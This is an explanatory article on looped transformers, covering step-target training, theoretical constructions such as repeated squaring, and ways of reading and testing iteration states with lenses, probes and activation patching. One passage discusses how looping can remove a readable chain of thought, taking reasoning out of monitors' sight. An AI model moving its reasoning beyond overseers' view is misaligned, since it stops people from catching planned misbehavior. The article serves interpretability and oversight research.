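# Supervising each iteration of a looped transformer as a reasoning step

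## Looped transformers and the idea of a step target

A looped transformer is a neural network, most often a language model, that runs its input through the same group of layers several times before it gives an output. The repeated passes allow more computation on a hard problem without adding weights or generating more text. The intermediate results exist only as long lists of numbers inside the network, so they aren't visible to a reader. Some researchers now grade the model after every pass by comparing its provisional answer with the result that a person working through the problem would have reached by that point. The result used to grade a particular pass is called its step target. Most of this work aims at better scores on long problems, but it could also help with oversight, because an outsider could follow the computation pass by pass if each pass really does carry out one intended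 step.

### Layers, hidden states and loops

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A transformer layer updates all these vectors at once. Self-attention first brings information from other positions in the text into each vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately.

A hidden state is the vector at a given position between two layers. It has 896 numbers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model that several researchers have converted to loop. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, or 151,936 scores in Qwen. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token.

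An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once, and each layer has its own weights. A looped transformer contains a recurrent block, a group of layers that it applies repeatedly with the same weights. One application is a loop, or iteration. The iteration state is what one loop passes on to the next: a hidden vector for every token position. If h(t) stands for the state after loop t and F for the recurrent block, the update is

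h(t+1) = F(h(t), p)

where p is the encoded input. Many models compute p with a prelude, a few layers that run once before the looping starts, and finish with a coda, a few layers that run once afterwards and lead to the output head. Feeding p back into the block at every loop is input injection. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, do it by joining h(t) and p end to end and using a matrix to shrink the result to normal width before the block runs.

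Injection matters most for models that were converted to loops after pretraining. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, reports that without injection, the states of a converted Qwen model drift within a few loops away from anything its layers processed in pretraining. In that model, only the state passes from one loop to the next, because attention connects token positions within a loop and does not access earlier loops.

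Effective depth is the number of layer applications in one forward pass, counting repeats, so a 4-layer block that runs 8 times has an effective depth of 32. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained this model without a prelude, coda or input injection, and compared it with an ordinary 32-layer transformer. The looped model has 3.22 million weights and the ordinary one has 25.72 million, but both took about 329 minutes to train because they do the same number of layer evaluations.

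If a model has a prelude and a coda, each of their layers counts once, as in the general formula in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025). Huginn, the model that Geiping and colleagues trained, has two prelude layers, a looped block of four layers and two coda layers. At 32 loops, its eight distinct layers unfold to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

Two models of equal effective depth can have different strengths. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), cites a comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and an ordinary 24-layer model. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

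### From Universal Transformers to Ouro

The idea goes back to Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*. Older recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, could copy strings or do simple logic on inputs longer than any they had trained on, and transformers could not. Dehghani and colleagues built a transformer that recurs over depth rather than over the text, revising every position in parallel and then repeating the revision. It could also stop revising some positions earlier than others. On bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles, it averaged 2.3 revisions per position when a question needed one supporting fact, 3.1 when it needed two and 3.8 when it needed three. This pattern is suggestive, but an average count doesn't show what happened in each revision.

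Large language models of this kind arrived in 2025. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens, with the number of loops chosen at random for each training sequence. When prompted to write out its working, it solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one loop and 35 to 42 percent with 32 loops, depending on the scoring rule.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of models that loop their entire stack of layers four times. The two Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Adapting a model that is already trained takes less compute. Shapiro divided Qwen's 24 layers into a prelude of 6, a recurrent block of 12 and a coda of 6, then trained the block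 to loop.

Looping matters to people who oversee AI systems because it can remove text that they would otherwise read. Reasoning models usually write out a chain of thought before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this text is worth reading even though it is often incomplete. In an ordinary transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, where a monitor can look for signs of planned misbehavior. A recurrent block can also pass results directly from its last layer back to its first, and it can pass far more information this way. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, calculate that a token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560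 numbers about 40,960. Kahn (2026) covered the concern for the general press in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses the technique. Monitors may still be able to detect some of the reasoning without the text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, worked with small models that reason in hidden vectors, though not by looping, and tried to detect when a model had relied on a hint in the question. Success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote its reasoning out.

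### Three ways to grade a relay

A small puzzle of Shapiro's illustrates the choice of training signal. A table lists, in scrambled order, who passes to whom: Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve, Eve to Kai, and so on. Ben starts with a token (an object like a relay baton), and the task is to find who holds it after three passes. The answer is Kai, and the natural way to find it is one lookup at a time, because each lookup gives the name to look up next.

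Suppose a looped model gets three loops for this question. Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from a target. To grade a loop before the last one, researchers need a reader, something that turns an iteration state into a prediction. They usually use the model's own coda and output head, applied as if the looping had stopped there. For analysis, they can instead use a probe, a small classifier trained separately on hidden states. The three kinds of loss differ in which loops they grade and which name they use as the target.

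| After loop | Outcome-only loss | Same-answer loss | Step targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no grade | Kai | Max |
| 2 | no grade | Kai | Eve |
| 3 | Kai | Kai | Kai |

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with an outcome-only loss, which scores every route to Kai equally. The model might make one pass per loop, make two passes in one loop and none in another, or even go the wrong way round. Sesodia and colleagues used a relay-like task on a closed ring of 16 nodes, where twelve steps forward and four steps backward end at the same place, so the two walks can't be distinguished from the final answer alone.

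The same-answer loss compares the output of every loop with the final answer. Ouro is trained this way, with the next token of the text as the answer at every loop. This loss suits a model that should be able to stop early and still give a usable answer. Le and colleagues describe a two-loop model in which putting slightly more weight on the first loop's loss raised that loop's accuracy from 42.1 to 46.0 percent without making the final loop worse.

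On the relay, however, the same-answer loss sets Kai as the target when the model has had time for perhaps one lookup. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAR* that this rewards shortcuts, because any regularity that helps the model guess the end of a short chain lowers the loss, whether or not it works on a long one.

The step targets are Max for loop 1, Eve for loop 2 and Kai for loop 3. Using step targets requires knowing the intermediate results, which is easy for a puzzle that a program generated and much harder for ordinary prose. It also requires a target schedule, a rule that assigns each step to a loop. The schedule here is one pass per loop, but the architecture doesn't require this, and two passes per loop would be equally valid if the block could compute both in one loop.

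Wang and colleagues compared the three losses on a task similar to the relay. Five boxes hold five items, a list of moves shuffles them, and the model must say what one box holds at the end. The researchers trained converted Qwen2.5-0.5B models on at most 16 moves and tested them on 256, with one loop per move. Guessing would score 20 percent. Outcome-only models scored 19, 26 and 36 percent in three runs, while models trained with step targets scored 99 or 100 percent.

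The same-answer models scored 21 percent in both runs, but they were trained differently, with a random number of loops. They are best compared with step-target models trained the same way, which scored 75 percent in one run and 30 percent in the other. All these models also had a correction that keeps the size of the hidden states constant from loop to loop. When Wang and colleagues removed it, models with step targets fell to 20 percent or below, no better than guessing. On this task, step targets made a very large difference, but only with the correction.

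### Decoded, computed, used

High accuracy on long problems is only indirect evidence of what any single loop did. Suppose a relay model has completed loop 2 and the reader outputs Eve. Concluding that the model has made two passes and will now make another from Eve requires separate evidence for three claims: that Eve can be decoded from the state, that loop 2 computed Eve, and that later loops use Eve to get to Kai.

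Decoding a name from the state shows only that the state contains enough information for that decoder to recover it. The information may be left over from earlier loops. In the ring task of Sesodia and colleagues, probes could still recover a node for about two loops after the walk had moved past it, but the model's own output head, applied to the same states, never gave passed nodes more than 10 percent of its probability. A probe on the relay might likewise recover Max's name long after the token had gone to Eve, and two decoders could give different answers about who is holding it.

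To show that loop 2 computed Eve, a researcher has to rule out that the lookup happened elsewhere. An earlier loop may have done it. When Sesodia and colleagues gave a model four loops for an eight-step walk, it performed several steps within single loops. The reader may also have done the lookup. In Shapiro's model, a state passes through six coda layers before the output head, and those layers may well be enough to look up one more line of the table. The state would then hold Max while the reader printed Eve, and the step target would count as met.

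The standard causal test of whether later loops use a state is to swap it for another. A researcher runs the model on two relays that share a table but start with different people, copies the state from one run into the other partway through, and lets the remaining loops finish. If the answer changes to that of the run that supplied the state, the later loops depend on the copied state. Sesodia and colleagues did this at the positions where the model forms its answer. In two of three trained models, the answer switched every time when the swap came after loop 2 or later. In the third, this happened only from loop 6 onward. Because the test replaces whole vectors, it shows that something in them matters, but not whether that is the name the reader decoded.

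The effect of a swap also depends on when it is made. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies a similar swap to a model that reasons through a series of hidden vectors placed along the text. Swapping in a different intermediate value at the start of the series changed the answer to match in 90.1 percent of cases, but doing so at the fifth vector changed it in only 0.5 percent.

Step correspondence means that loop t computes step t of the intended procedure and later loops use the result. A step-target loss, however, scores only what the reader decodes. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, explain the difficulty by noting that the same hidden vectors go to the reader for a prediction and to the next loop as input. The loss directly affects the parts of the state that the reader uses, but the next loop receives the whole state.

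## How much reasoning one loop can carry

A recurrent block can make one pass per loop, as in the relay, but it can also work much faster. Researchers have shown both by choosing weights by hand and proving that a looped transformer with those weights reaches the right answer in a given number of loops. In an early example described by Le and colleagues, Giannou and colleagues (2023) programmed a looped transformer to execute instructions written into its input. Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

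### One loop per written token

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove that a looped transformer can reproduce a chain of thought with one loop per token. For any ordinary transformer with L layers that reads n tokens and then writes m more, always choosing the highest-scoring token, some looped transformer gives the same output after m loops.

The construction appends m blank tokens to the input and fills in one per loop. Its recurrent block has about as many layers as the original model, plus a fixed number of extra ones. Every position stores a counter of the loop number, so that in loop t everything before blank t stays frozen. The block computes scores for the next token as the original model would. A small network then picks the highest-scoring token and turns it back into an input vector, as happens when a model generates a token and receives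 it as input. Attention moves this vector one position to the right, into blank t. Later blanks change too, but subsequent loops overwrite them.

After loop t, the state contains the first t tokens of the chain of thought, one per position, and a simple lookup can decode them. Each loop corresponds to one reasoning step by design, but a step here is a single token. A line such as "Ben passes to Max" takes several tokens, so this model would need several loops for one pass of the relay.

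The result also requires the original model to decode deterministically, because the construction can't imitate random sampling. The looped model needs the m blank positions, a constant number of additional attention heads, and hidden vectors that grow with the logarithm of n + m to hold the counters. Le and colleagues point out that one can't credit the result to looping alone, since the blanks and the wider vectors also add capacity. They also note that these requirements are for one construction, and another may need less.

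### Eight passes in three loops

Many problems need far fewer loops than written steps. One example is the relay extended to ten people in a ring. Ben passes the token to Max, and it then goes to Eve, Kai, Ana, Leo, Ida, Tom, Zoe and Sam, who passes it back to Ben. The input lists the ten pairs in scrambled order. Everyone passes to exactly one person and receives from exactly one, so the table is a permutation. The question is who holds the token eight passes after Ben, and the answer is Zoe.

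A model that works by single hops keeps one name in its state and looks up the next name in each loop. After loops 1 to 8, the state holds Max, Eve, Kai, Ana, Leo, Ida, Tom and Zoe, respectively.

A model that works by repeated squaring updates the whole table instead. If f(x) is the person x passes to, then f(f(x)) is the person two passes on. Loop 1 computes this for all ten people at once, which self-attention can do because all positions can look up other positions in parallel. Ben's entry changes from Max to Eve. Loop 2 applies the same operation to the new table. Ben's entry is Eve and Eve's is Ana, so Ben's entry becomes Ana, four passes on. In loop 3, Ana's entry is Zoe, so Ben's entry becomes Zoe, eight passes on.

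| Person | Input (1 pass) | After loop 1 (2 passes) | After loop 2 (4 passes) | After loop 3 (8 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Max | Eve | Ana | **Zoe** |
| Max | Eve | Kai | Leo | Sam |
| Eve | Kai | Ana | Ida | Ben |
| Kai | Ana | Leo | Tom | Max |
| Ana | Leo | Ida | Zoe | Eve |
| Leo | Ida | Tom | Sam | Kai |
| Ida | Tom | Zoe | Ben | Ana |
| Tom | Zoe | Sam | Max | Leo |
| Zoe | Sam | Ben | Eve | Ida |
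| Sam | Ben | Max | Kai | Tom |

Seven people hold the token between Ben and Zoe. Of these, Max appears in Ben's entry in the input, and only Eve and Ana appear there during the loops. Kai, Leo, Ida and Tom never appear in Ben's entry, but they do appear in other rows. For example, Max's entry after loop 1 is Kai. A reader could combine Ben's input entry with Max's row to find that Kai holds the token after three passes, but no loop computes that result.

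Squaring takes fewer loops than single hops but more lookups. It makes thirty lookups, ten in each loop, compared with eight for single hops, and only seven of the thirty contribute to the answer. The saving in loops grows quickly with the length of the walk, and squaring covers 1,024 passes in ten loops.

The intermediate results also depend on the number of passes. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) handles numbers that aren't powers of two by storing a second, running result beside each entry. The running result includes a jump only if the jump's length is one of the powers of two that add up to the number of passes. Seven passes is 1 + 2 + 4, so Ben's running result would go from Max to Kai to Tom. Six is 2 + 4, so it would go from Eve to Ida.

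### Where a few loops are enough

Sanford and colleagues used this method for p-hop induction. The model starts at the last letter of a string, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that letter, and hops to the letter right after it. The next hop starts from there. In their example, baebcabebdea, the final a leads to b, and that b leads to c. The first two layers compute single hops, and each further layer doubles the number of hops the model can cover.

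Saunshi and colleagues turn this into a single layer that loops ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 times for p hops, or seven times for 32 hops. The layer contains the attention heads for both the preparation and the doubling, and a loop counter in the state switches on the ones that the current loop needs. The same weights can therefore perform different operations in different loops.

They also give a construction for combining a list of n group elements in ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five items. In each loop, two attention heads bring neighbouring elements together, and a small network looks up each pair's combination in a stored multiplication table and replaces the pair with it, which halves the list. On the box-shuffling task described earlier, 256 moves would take eight loops instead of 256, but the table would need 120²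 = 14,400 hidden units. The model would combine moves 1 and 2, moves 3 and 4, and so on, so it would never compute the arrangement after move 3.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* covers graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. Let B_ℓ(i, j) be true if a route of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j. Each loop computes

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) = true if, for some k, both B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are true.

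The construction handles a network of n points with ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops of a two-layer block, plus 17 layers before the loops and one after. For 128 points, that means seven loops and a modest effective depth of 32. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as workspace, more than two million for 128 points, so it is a proof of possibility rather than a practical design.

These shortcuts have limits. Under a standard conjecture about parallel algorithms, Sanford and colleagues show that a transformer of limited width needs at least about log p layers to solve p-hop induction. For some other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, even a logarithmic number of loops is probably too few. Merrill and Sabharwal note that if it were enough, every efficiently solvable problem could be parallelised, which most theorists doubt. Such problems may require a long sequence of dependent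 steps.

### Parallel loops and sampled text

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares looped models with models that write a chain of thought by describing a computation as a graph. Each node is a small operation, and arrows show which results it needs. A model that writes a chain of thought can evaluate one node per token, so the number of steps grows with the graph's size, which is its number of nodes. A looped model that is wide enough can evaluate all nodes at the same level together, so the number of loops grows only with the graph's depth, which is the length of its longest path.

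Following the relay one hop at a time gives a chain of eight nodes, whose depth equals its size, so looping gains nothing on that graph. Repeated squaring answers the same question with a graph of thirty nodes and depth three. The theorem gives the number of loops for a particular graph, but a person or a training process still has to choose the graph.

For problems with yes-or-no answers, looping and chain of thought can be compared exactly. The class TC^k contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority-vote gates can solve in depth proportional to (log n)^k. Xu and Sato prove that looped models with (log n)^k loops solve exactly these problems, given enough width and numerical precision. With the same number of written steps, a chain of thought stays within TC^(k−1), because log n tokens can spell out only polynomially many texts, and a shallow circuit can check them all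 in parallel. If the two classes differ, as theorists generally assume, looping is strictly stronger at equal step counts.

A loop and a written step take different amounts of computation, because a loop recomputes every position while a written step adds one token. Xu and Sato argue that the two take similar time on modern hardware, which handles parallel work well. The looped model must also store its parallel results. Since looping doesn't lengthen the text, they had to assume in an earlier version, *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), that these results fit into memory proportional to the length of the input.

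They also trained small models on four tasks that parallelise well. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 group elements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity, 32 points | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

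On the group task, accuracy reached 100 percent at six loops, which is log₂ 64. This is consistent with the model combining elements in pairs, although accuracy alone can't show what any particular loop did. The edit distance results are less favourable to looping, since the longest chain of thought scored best.

Chain of thought has the advantage over loops on problems where randomness helps, such as estimating how many solutions a set of constraints has when there are too many to list. Known methods for some of these problems draw random candidates and extrapolate from them. A chain of thought can do this because the model samples each token as it reasons, whereas loops apply a fixed function to the state and make no random choices before the next output token. Xu and Sato prove that sampled chains can solve some approximate counting problems that loops can't, even with polynomially many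 loops, assuming that randomised methods are more powerful than deterministic ones here. The same holds for sampling evenly from a set of solutions. When they trained models to produce valid colourings of a graph, the looped model concentrated on a smaller subset of the colourings, while chain of thought came closer to an even spread.

### Step targets choose an algorithm

Choosing a step-target loss means choosing which of these methods a model should use. Suppose that a model with eight loops has learned repeated squaring and keeps the answer once it has found it. Decoding Ben's entry gives Eve after loop 1, Ana after loop 2, and Zoe from loop 3 on. If the targets are single hops, the first three are Max, Eve and Kai, and the model doesn't match its target until loop 8. It has the right answer from loop 3, yet the loss penalises seven of its eight loops and pushes it towards a slower method.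 In return, the supervisor gets a sequence of states that a person can check one line of the table at a time.

The supervisor could use Eve, Ana and Zoe as step targets instead and train the model with three loops. These targets are just as valid, but they cover much less of the computation. Ben's final entry depends on Ana's entry after loop 2, which depends on Ida's after loop 1, and the supervisor grades neither. To specify the whole method, the supervisor would have to grade all ten rows after every loop.

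The constructions above don't show which method a model will learn without step targets, or whether it will learn one at all. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study a harder variant of the relay. The model has to apply k permutations from its input, alternating with k hidden ones that it must learn during training. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this by doubling. But if the training data contain only problems of full length k, a broad class of learning methods used as a stand-in for gradient descent needs either data or computing time exponential in k. If the data also include problems of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, gradient descent succeeds with a polynomial number of examples, whether the short problems come first or are mixed in with the long ones. The doubling method passes through these same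 lengths, so easier problems can help a model learn the fast method without anyone grading its intermediate states.

Experiments confirm that training can find methods that cover more than one hop per layer or loop. Sanford and colleagues trained ordinary, unlooped transformers on a mixture of problems with 0 to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five layers for 8 and six layers for 16, and the attention patterns resembled the jumps in the hand-built version. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, a single layer scored 49.0 percent on 32 hops when run once and 99.5 percent when looped six times, although one hop per loop would have covered only six hops.

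Other trained models do not advance at a fixed pace. On permutation walks, the looped model of Sesodia and colleagues changes its pace with the number of loops, and *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a model, also graded only on its final answer, that advanced mainly one node per loop on one walk and mainly two on another.

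## How an iteration's state is read and tested

A relay model that makes one pass per loop can give the same answers as one that squares its table, so researchers have to examine the iteration states to tell them apart. They read a state with the model's output head, its coda or a trained probe. Reading a name from a state can't show that later loops use it, so researchers also change the state and let the run continue to see whether the state matters.

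### Stopping the loop early

The cheapest reader is the logit lens. A researcher stops the model after loop t, takes the hidden vector at the position where the answer would appear, and applies the model's own final normalisation and output head:

p(t) = softmax(W · norm(h(t)))

Here W is the output head's matrix. The researcher trains nothing, so the name can't come from a classifier that has learned the task itself. If Eve gets nearly all the probability after loop 2 of the relay, then Eve is decodable in the same form the model uses for its answers.

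The researcher still has to choose which positions to read. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied two looped models that follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. In one model, the current entity was readable at the answer position and almost never at the positions of the relations. In the other, each intermediate entity was readable at the position of the relation that led to it. For this second model, the paper reports each entity's highest probability over all loops, because readability fades after its peak. The peak shows that the entity was readable after some loop, but a claim about loop t needs the reading taken after loop t.

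Sesodia and colleagues score the probability of the complete number for nodes 10 to 15 in their ring task, because these two-digit names take more than one token. They also checked the lens itself and found that after the last loop it reproduced the model's real accuracy exactly in every run they probed. On an untrained model, it never gave any node a probability above 0.002.

Training strongly affects what the lens can read. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applies it to Ouro, which is trained with a loss on the output head's predictions after every loop. At the end of loop 3, the lens's top token already matched the model's final choice 92 percent of the time. One layer before the end of loop 4, it matched only 71 percent of the time, even though this point is much later in the computation. A step-target loss also trains each loop through the output head,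 so if the lens then shows Max, Eve and Kai in order, that mostly confirms that training reduced the loss.

### Decoding through the coda

In a model with a coda, the output head never receives the state directly during normal use. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, therefore compared two readers on Huginn. If C stands for the coda's two layers, they are

logit lens: scores = W · norm(h)

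coda lens: scores = W · norm(C(norm(h)))

In one arithmetic example, the logit lens decoded the state after the block's last layer as tokens including "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the block's first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". The right lens therefore depends on which layer's state is being decoded.

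The coda lens suits the end of a loop, where the coda normally takes over, but the coda might make the last relay pass itself. Shapiro checked a reader of this kind against a simulated perfect executor. That check tests whether the scoring is right, but not whether the coda performed part of the computation. One way to test this is to try recovering the name from the single vector that enters the coda, using a reader too simple to do a lookup.

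### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe reads one hidden vector h by computing a score for each possible answer as A·h + b, where the researcher fits A and b to examples. For the ten-person relay, the researcher would run the model on thousands of relays, record the vector after loop 2, label it with the person who holds the token after two passes, fit the probe to these examples, and test it on new relays.

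The simplicity is deliberate. The input already determines that Eve holds the token after two passes, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently powerful probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole input. High accuracy might then reflect the probe's learning and not the model's. They proposed measuring how well the same kind of probe does on a control task, and subtracting:

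selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The real task was to name each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the representation, because the network learned the random labels almost as well.

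Sesodia and colleagues use a different control, a probe trained on shuffled labels. They call a node decodable when selectivity reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their control is easier to pass than one that gives each word a fixed random label. A strong probe can learn fixed labels and apply them to new sentences, but shuffled labels contain no rule to learn. Almost any probe trained on them will therefore score near chance on new prompts, and subtracting the control score removes little more than lucky guesses. In their experiments, the control score never exceeded 19 percent, with chance at about 6 percent.

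Two other precautions therefore matter more. The main probes were trained and tested on separate prompts, so no table appeared in both sets, though some other results come from an earlier split that allowed this overlap. Probes were also run on an untrained model, where accuracy stayed within one percentage point of chance, so the signal must come from what the model learned.

Probes can also help estimate which loop produced a result. If a linear probe can't decode the name "Eve" after loop 1 but can after loop 2, loop 2 may have computed the name. But it may only have converted information that was already present into a form the probe can read.

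### Swapping states between two relays

Researchers use the term "activation patching" for the state swap described earlier. Suppose two runs of a three-loop model use the same table of the ten-person ring and the same number of passes, three. The recipient run starts with Ben, so its correct answer is Kai. The donor run starts with Ana, so its correct answer is Tom.

If the model makes one pass per loop, the state after loop 2 holds Eve in the recipient and Ida in the donor. The researcher copies the donor's vector at the answer position into the recipient and runs loop 3. If the model outputs Tom, loop 3 relied on the copied vector. If it still outputs Kai, it produced the recipient's answer without the overwritten vector. Any other name suggests that the swap just disrupted the computation.

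The copy must exclude some positions. Without input injection, only the iteration state passes to the next loop, so copying it at every position would make the rest of the run identical to the donor's, and the model would output Tom regardless of how it works. Sesodia and colleagues copied the state at two positions, the one that predicts the answer's first digit and the one that holds that digit. When they copied only at the first of these, the first digit changed, but the second digit of a two-digit answer became the donor's in fewer than a tenth of cases.

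Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two conclusions that such a test can support. If Kai disappears, the overwritten vector was necessary for Kai, and if Tom appears, the donor's vector was sufficient for Tom, given everything the two runs share. They stress that a patch can only trace the difference between its two prompts. Here both runs have the same table and number of passes, so the swap can't locate the parts of the model that read the table or count the passes.

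With a shared table, we also can't tell what the copied vector contained. It may have held Ida, whom loop 3 then looked up, or the donor may already have worked out Tom by loop 2, and loop 3 merely kept him. A donor with a different table can separate these cases. Suppose the donor starts with Zoe, and in its table Zoe passes to Leo, Leo to Ida and Ida to Sam. Its state after loop 2 again holds Ida, but its own answer is Sam.

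| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Kai | The recipient's answer did not depend on the overwritten vector |
| Sam | The copied vector brought along the donor's answer or part of its table |
| Tom | Loop 3 looked up Ida in the recipient's table |

An output of "Tom" is the most informative outcome because neither run would have produced it alone. It is direct evidence that loop 3 took the name from the copied vector and performed the next step on it.

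Liang and colleagues ran this type of test on one of their models. Just before a loop, they replaced the vector at the answer position with the donor's, and they read the result just after the loop. In 94 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the step, the result was the recipient's next relation applied to the donor's entity. Sesodia and colleagues got a much weaker result when the donor had a different ring. The node that combined the two walks appeared in at most 19 percent of cases in one model and at about chance in four others. Their swaps with a shared ring therefore don't show that later loops take a name from the state and look it up in the recipient's table.

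A swap that changes nothing is hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the model may have redundant circuits, or that the copied value may not fit its new context. In a looped model, the next loop may also rebuild what the researcher replaced. Wang and Reid had to repeat their edits in every remaining loop of Ouro for this reason.

### Replacing only the step variable

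Even at a single position, the copied vector may hold more than a name. It could also record how many loops have passed, or whether the name is ready for the next lookup. Researchers can narrow the patch, since, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, the same method works on whole layers, single neurons or any subspace, meaning a chosen set of directions in the vector. If v is a direction of length 1 that supposedly carries the step variable, the narrower patch is

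h_new = h_recipient + (v·h_donor − v·h_recipient) v

This replaces the recipient's value along v with the donor's and leaves everything else unchanged. A variable whose value can be any of ten names would normally need several such directions.

The answer can now switch to the donor's even if v is not where the model stores the name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows why. Suppose the vector has just two numbers, and is (2, 0) in the donor and (0, 0) in the recipient. No later layer reads the first number. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 in both runs.

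Copying the whole vector gives (2, 0), and the answer stays the same. Patching along the diagonal between the two axes gives (1, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the answer may switch because the patch has activated a pathway that the model wasn't using. The variable that the test appears to reveal would then be a product of the patch.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion inside the small networks that transform each vector within a layer. They argue that patches to the vectors passed between layers, which include iteration states, are less prone to it. A random direction of the same length is a useful control for such edits. In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, adding a direction they identified raised accuracy from 9.4 to 93.8 percent, while adding a random one left it at 9.4 percent.

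### Tracing a loop back to its training data

Patching and probing examine a model after training. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, ask instead which training examples shaped what happens in each loop. Their method, Step-Decomposed Influence, builds on an existing score called TracIn. Both use gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would change the loss on an example. If the gradients of a training example z and a test example z′ point in similar directions, training on z should also reduce the loss on z′. TracIn multiplies the two gradients together at several saved stages k of training and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate η:

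TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ gₖ(z) · gₖ(z′)

A recurrent block uses the same weights in every loop, so its gradient is a sum of parts, one for each loop. Let φₖ,ₜ(z′) be the part of the test gradient that comes from using the weights in loop t. The influence of z on that loop is

Iₜ(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ gₖ(z) · φₖ,ₜ(z′)

These scores add up exactly to the TracIn score for the block, but opposite scores in different loops can cancel in that total. An example that scores +5 in loop 1 and −5 in loop 6 has a total of zero. Full gradients take too much memory to store for every loop and example, so Kaissis and colleagues compress them with random projections during the calculation. On a model with 135 million weights and 32 loops, the compression caused an average error of about 4 percent.

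The researchers' first algorithmic test was parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The model used one loop per bit and, though trained on at most 21 bits, was always right on 40-bit strings. On the alternating string 0101…, the influence scores rose and fell with a period of four loops, so the researchers examined the states and found that they cycled through four clusters. They then replaced the output head with a table that assigns "odd" or "even" to each cluster. The table was always right on new alternating strings and about 93 percent accurate on the ordinary 40-bit test. The running count of ones in 0101… goes even, odd, odd, even and then repeats, so one would expect this cycle from a model that processes one bit per loop.

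In the second test, on Sudoku, the influence of training puzzles lasted into later loops when the test puzzles were harder. These harder puzzles also gained the most from extra loops. The difficulty of the training puzzles had much less effect on when their influence occurred. On hard test puzzles, hard training puzzles had 25.3 percent of their influence in the second half of the loops, compared with 24.3 percent for easy ones.

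An influence score doesn't establish that a name is decodable, that a loop computed it or that later loops use it. In the parity test, the clusters provided the evidence about the mechanism, and the scores only suggested where to look. Kaissis and colleagues acknowledge that similar gradients don't prove that removing an example would change the model's behaviour. They define a version of the score that compares every loop on the training example with every loop on the test example. This version could show whether grading loop 2 mainly affects loop 2 or also affects the other loops through the shared weights, but they did not try it on a model with step targets.

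### When a reading misleads

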